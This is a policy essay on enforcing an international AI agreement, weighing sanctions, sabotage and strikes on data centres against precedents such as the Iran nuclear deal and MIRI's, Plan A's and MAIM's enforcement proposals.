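Inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. The Trump administration objected that the limits would expire and did not cover missiles or Iran's support for armed groups, and in May 2018 it left the deal and restored American sanctions. Astral Codex Ten says the agreement "barely made it two years". Iran stayed within the limits for about another year and then broke them one by one. By 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, not far from the 90 per cent typical of weapons. Iran was penalised while it was complying, even though inspectors had made no mistake.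 A government considering an AI agreement would have to account for the risk of such a political reversal as well as the risk of a false alarm.

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's board again found Iran in breach. Israel attacked the next day, and on June 22 American bombers struck Natanz, Fordow and a site at Isfahan. Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors. In August, Britain, France and Germany started the 30-day procedure, and UN sanctions returned in September, though Russia and China refused to recognise them. Inspectors later returned to some undamaged sites, but at the end of 2025 they still could not check what had happened to about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further.

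| Penalty | Cost to the accused | Cost to the accusers | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accusations and trade restrictions against Russia, 2013–2018 | Slight | Years in which only Russia built the missile | None visible |
| End of the 1987 treaty, 2019 | Loss of the ban on new American missiles | Loss of legal limits on Russian ones | Russia kept the missile and, according to Ukraine, fired it in the war there |
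| International sanctions on Iran, 2006–2015 | Oil exports roughly halved between 2011 and 2013 | Lost trade and years of diplomacy | Enrichment grew at first, then Iran accepted limits in return for relief |
| American sanctions on Iran from 2018 | Oil exports fell sharply again | A split with European allies and the loss of the deal's limits | Iran enriched more uranium, to higher levels |
| Strikes on Iran, June 2025 | More than 1,000 deaths and severe damage to enrichment plants | About 30 deaths in Israel and the loss of most inspections | Iran said that enrichment had stopped, but inspectors could not account for the uranium |

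The sanctions before 2015 worked best, probably because Iran could end them by accepting terms it found acceptable, including some enrichment, which the United States had long opposed. The strikes did more physical damage in twelve days than sanctions had done in years, but they left the accusers knowing much less about the programme. An attack on a hidden data centre could have the same effect if the government then expelled inspectors from its declared data centres.

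### MIRI's steps towards force

MIRI proposes that coalition members begin with diplomatic pressure, trade restrictions and visa bans. If these failed, members would move on to cyberattacks, then to seizing or disabling hardware, and in extreme cases to destroying it. The same measures would apply to countries that never joined. A member that wanted to leave would have to spend 12 months helping to neutralise its large clusters, and it would still face these measures afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence.

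The early steps are believable against most countries. These countries can neither make advanced chips nor do without trade with both the United States and China, and the coalition could refuse to sell them chips or buy their AI services. It could also demand an inspection within 24 hours. If a new training method made the existing limits inadequate, the coalition's technical body could immediately tighten them for 30 days unless the governing council objected. But sanctions take time to hurt, and RAND's modelling suggests that this kind of punishment deters less as AGI approaches.

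The history MIRI cites is less encouraging than it implies. MIRI presents North Korea and Iran as good examples of how other countries can deal with a government that pursues forbidden technology. North Korea kept its nuclear weapons despite crippling sanctions, and repeated sabotage delayed Iran's programme without ending it.

If the cheat were the United States or China, the coalition would lose one of its two main enforcers. Sanctions would also be expensive for the countries imposing them. In April 2025, the United States raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 per cent. China restricted exports of rare earths, which American factories need, and by mid-May both governments had suspended most of the new tariffs. Governments might hold out longer over a hidden AI project than over trade, but the cheat would already know which exports its rival depends on.

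Punishing a cheater by force would be even harder. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear plants in 1963 and 1964, before China had a bomb, and decided against it. In 1969, a Soviet official asked an American diplomat how the United States would react to a Soviet attack on China's nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union never carried one out.

MIRI replies that its proposal assumes leaders who believe superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Such leaders would tell other countries to accept monitoring or risk having their AI infrastructure destroyed, even if those countries might see this as a provocation and retaliate. The threat is rational if stopping a project has the very high value used earlier. But a government that is secretly building superintelligence presumably doesn't share the leaders' belief. It might dismiss the ultimatum as a bluff, or see the attack as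 an attempt to cripple a competitor.

### Putting computers where the rival can destroy them

Plan A's threat to destroy a cheat's chips is meant to work without a war between nuclear powers. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* says the plan would put new Chinese data centres in Canada, as well as American ones in Mongolia, so that each side could destroy the other's without bloodshed. Because neither would have to bomb the other's territory, this is the best of the three schemes for punishing a nuclear-armed cheat. It would also work faster than sanctions, though Davidson doubts it would be fast enough.

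Friedman objects that the plan treats the host countries as convenient land, although they have their own interests and would bargain for them. He also warns that exposed data centres may tempt a rival to seize them or attack first, and that a rival may destroy them in a false alarm. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi, a blogger who follows AI policy, quotes a reader who can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres put there because the United States could easily attack them. Zvi doesn't think this is an especially hard problem if the arrangement makes economic sense.

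The threat to destroy a cheating government's computers is hardest to believe when the breach is small. A government that carries it out can expect to lose its own computers, and by then much of both economies may depend on such machines. A president who would accept that loss to stop an imminent bid for dominance might not accept it over a training run 5 per cent above the limit. A government that wanted to cheat could exploit this reluctance by committing a series of small breaches.

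A critic of the AI Futures Project says its plan offers almost nothing between talking and destruction, and asks whether the plan is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". In the plan's own example, a Chinese company finds a way for AI systems to keep learning on the job, and American regulators want the method banned. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they agree.

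One of the plan's authors replies that research transparency and the threat of destruction would significantly improve on the present even without a fixed procedure, and that the team would gladly adopt a better one. The critic answers that the lack of a procedure would itself deter governments from signing. An agreement could instead list breaches and their consequences in advance, as in the hypothetical pact described in War on the Rocks. For example, suspending access to new chips for a month would be a credible punishment for a run slightly over the limit.

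The same critic fears that a government might use the threat for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If the American economy depended more on AI chips than the Chinese economy did, China could gain an advantage by provoking the destruction of both countries' chips. Nuclear deterrence also has clearer warning signs. Radar can show that missiles are in the air, but a dangerous AI project might be visible only to a panel of experts who disagree about what they see.

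### Sabotage without a treaty

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that great powers can already deter one another from racing to superintelligence. They said any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, first by hacking and if necessary by attacking its data centres. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep deterrence stable, they recommend that states spell out how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what happens inside them. Zvi describes Plan A's threat to destroy chips as a version of MAIM.

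Supporters hope that if no country can build superintelligence without its rivals' consent, each will have to develop AI on terms the others can accept, even if the terms are unwritten. Sabotage would also avoid the problem of the veto, because it requires no vote.

Covert hacking is the most believable punishment. Stuxnet showed that states will do it, and Iran did not go to war over it. It can also take effect quickly if the attackers already have access to the target, though getting that access may take years. However, the damage is temporary. Suppose each attack sets a project back three months and attackers succeed once every six months. A year's work would then take two years, which would help a rival that could use the extra year to negotiate or catch up.

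Hidden sabotage is also a poor warning. If engineers blame a ruined training run on a software fault, their government learns nothing about its rival's resolve. The attackers could claim responsibility, but then the government would know which weaknesses to repair and may feel obliged to retaliate.

Bombing a data centre would end the ambiguity, but it would greatly raise the risk of war. Nuclear powers sometimes use limited force against one another. India bombed sites in Pakistan in May 2025, and the two countries fought for four days without using nuclear weapons. But a data centre that both sides thought could decide the balance of power would be a far more important target, and its owner would have a strong reason to defend it or strike back.

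There is also no agreement on what would trigger an attack. A government might order one when a rival started a large training run, when the rival's AI systems began to automate research, or only when superintelligence looked close. Attacking at the start of a large training run would often hit a project that posed no danger of producing superintelligence. If the government waited until superintelligence looked close, the rival might already have copied its model elsewhere. The openness that MAIM recommends would make mistakes less likely, but it would also show an attacker where to strike, so a government that feared attack would have a reason to refuse such openness.

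### Officials who explain the evidence away

All these schemes rely on somebody admitting that a breach has happened. *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, an essay drafted with the help of AI systems, argues that this is Plan A's weakest point. Somebody has to decide whether missing computing power is an accounting error or part of a hidden project. The essay points out that in the failures the plan itself lists, the monitoring often works but people explain away what it reveals. For example, regulators defer to companies, and leaders approve systems because they want their own programmes to succeed.

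Officials may also choose to stay silent. *The Spotlight’s Harsh Glare* draws on declassified American records about nuclear proliferation. It finds that American leaders obscured violations when they thought that a country's progress was irreversible and that news of it would lead others to cheat. Otherwise they shared what they knew, to reassure other states and organise punishment. By the same logic, a government that found a rival's AI project too late to stop it might say nothing and secretly restart its own.

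Other interests can have the same effect. From 1985 to 1989, American presidents certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear device, despite growing evidence of its weapons programme. Without the certification, US law would have cut off aid to Pakistan, which was helping the United States against Soviet forces in Afghanistan.

Plan A's defenders can reply that incentives matter more than character, because a government that expects to lose its computers has no reason to cheat. The essay accepts this for things auditors can count, but argues that incentives cannot stop people from interpreting ambiguous evidence to suit themselves. Its own remedy is a code of conduct under which officials are expected to tell the truth and repair the harm they cause, but this would do little to restrain an official who had already decided to ignore the evidence.

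Letting more officials report directly to the other parties would probably help more. Suppose a report has to pass through four officials, each with an independent 80 per cent chance of passing it on. It would reach the top only 41 per cent of the time. If all four received the report and any of them could send it directly to the other parties, it would get through 99.8 per cent of the time. There would also be more false alarms. If each official had an independent 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm over a harmless anomaly, the chance that at least one would do so is about 19 per cent. A direct report should therefore lead to an inspection before any penalty.

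The Iran deal's 30-day rule offers another remedy. If a member's access to shared chips or models lapsed automatically after an unresolved complaint, officials who wanted to protect that member would have to intervene. A rival could abuse such a rule by filing false complaints, so it suits penalties that governments can reverse.

In an agreement between the United States and China, each country's regulators would probably be most tempted to excuse a breach by a domestic company whose success mattered to the economy. The two governments would have much less reason to excuse each other. Between them, the greater danger may be a false accusation, as in 2003, when American and British leaders treated Iraq's missing records as proof of weapons that no longer existed.
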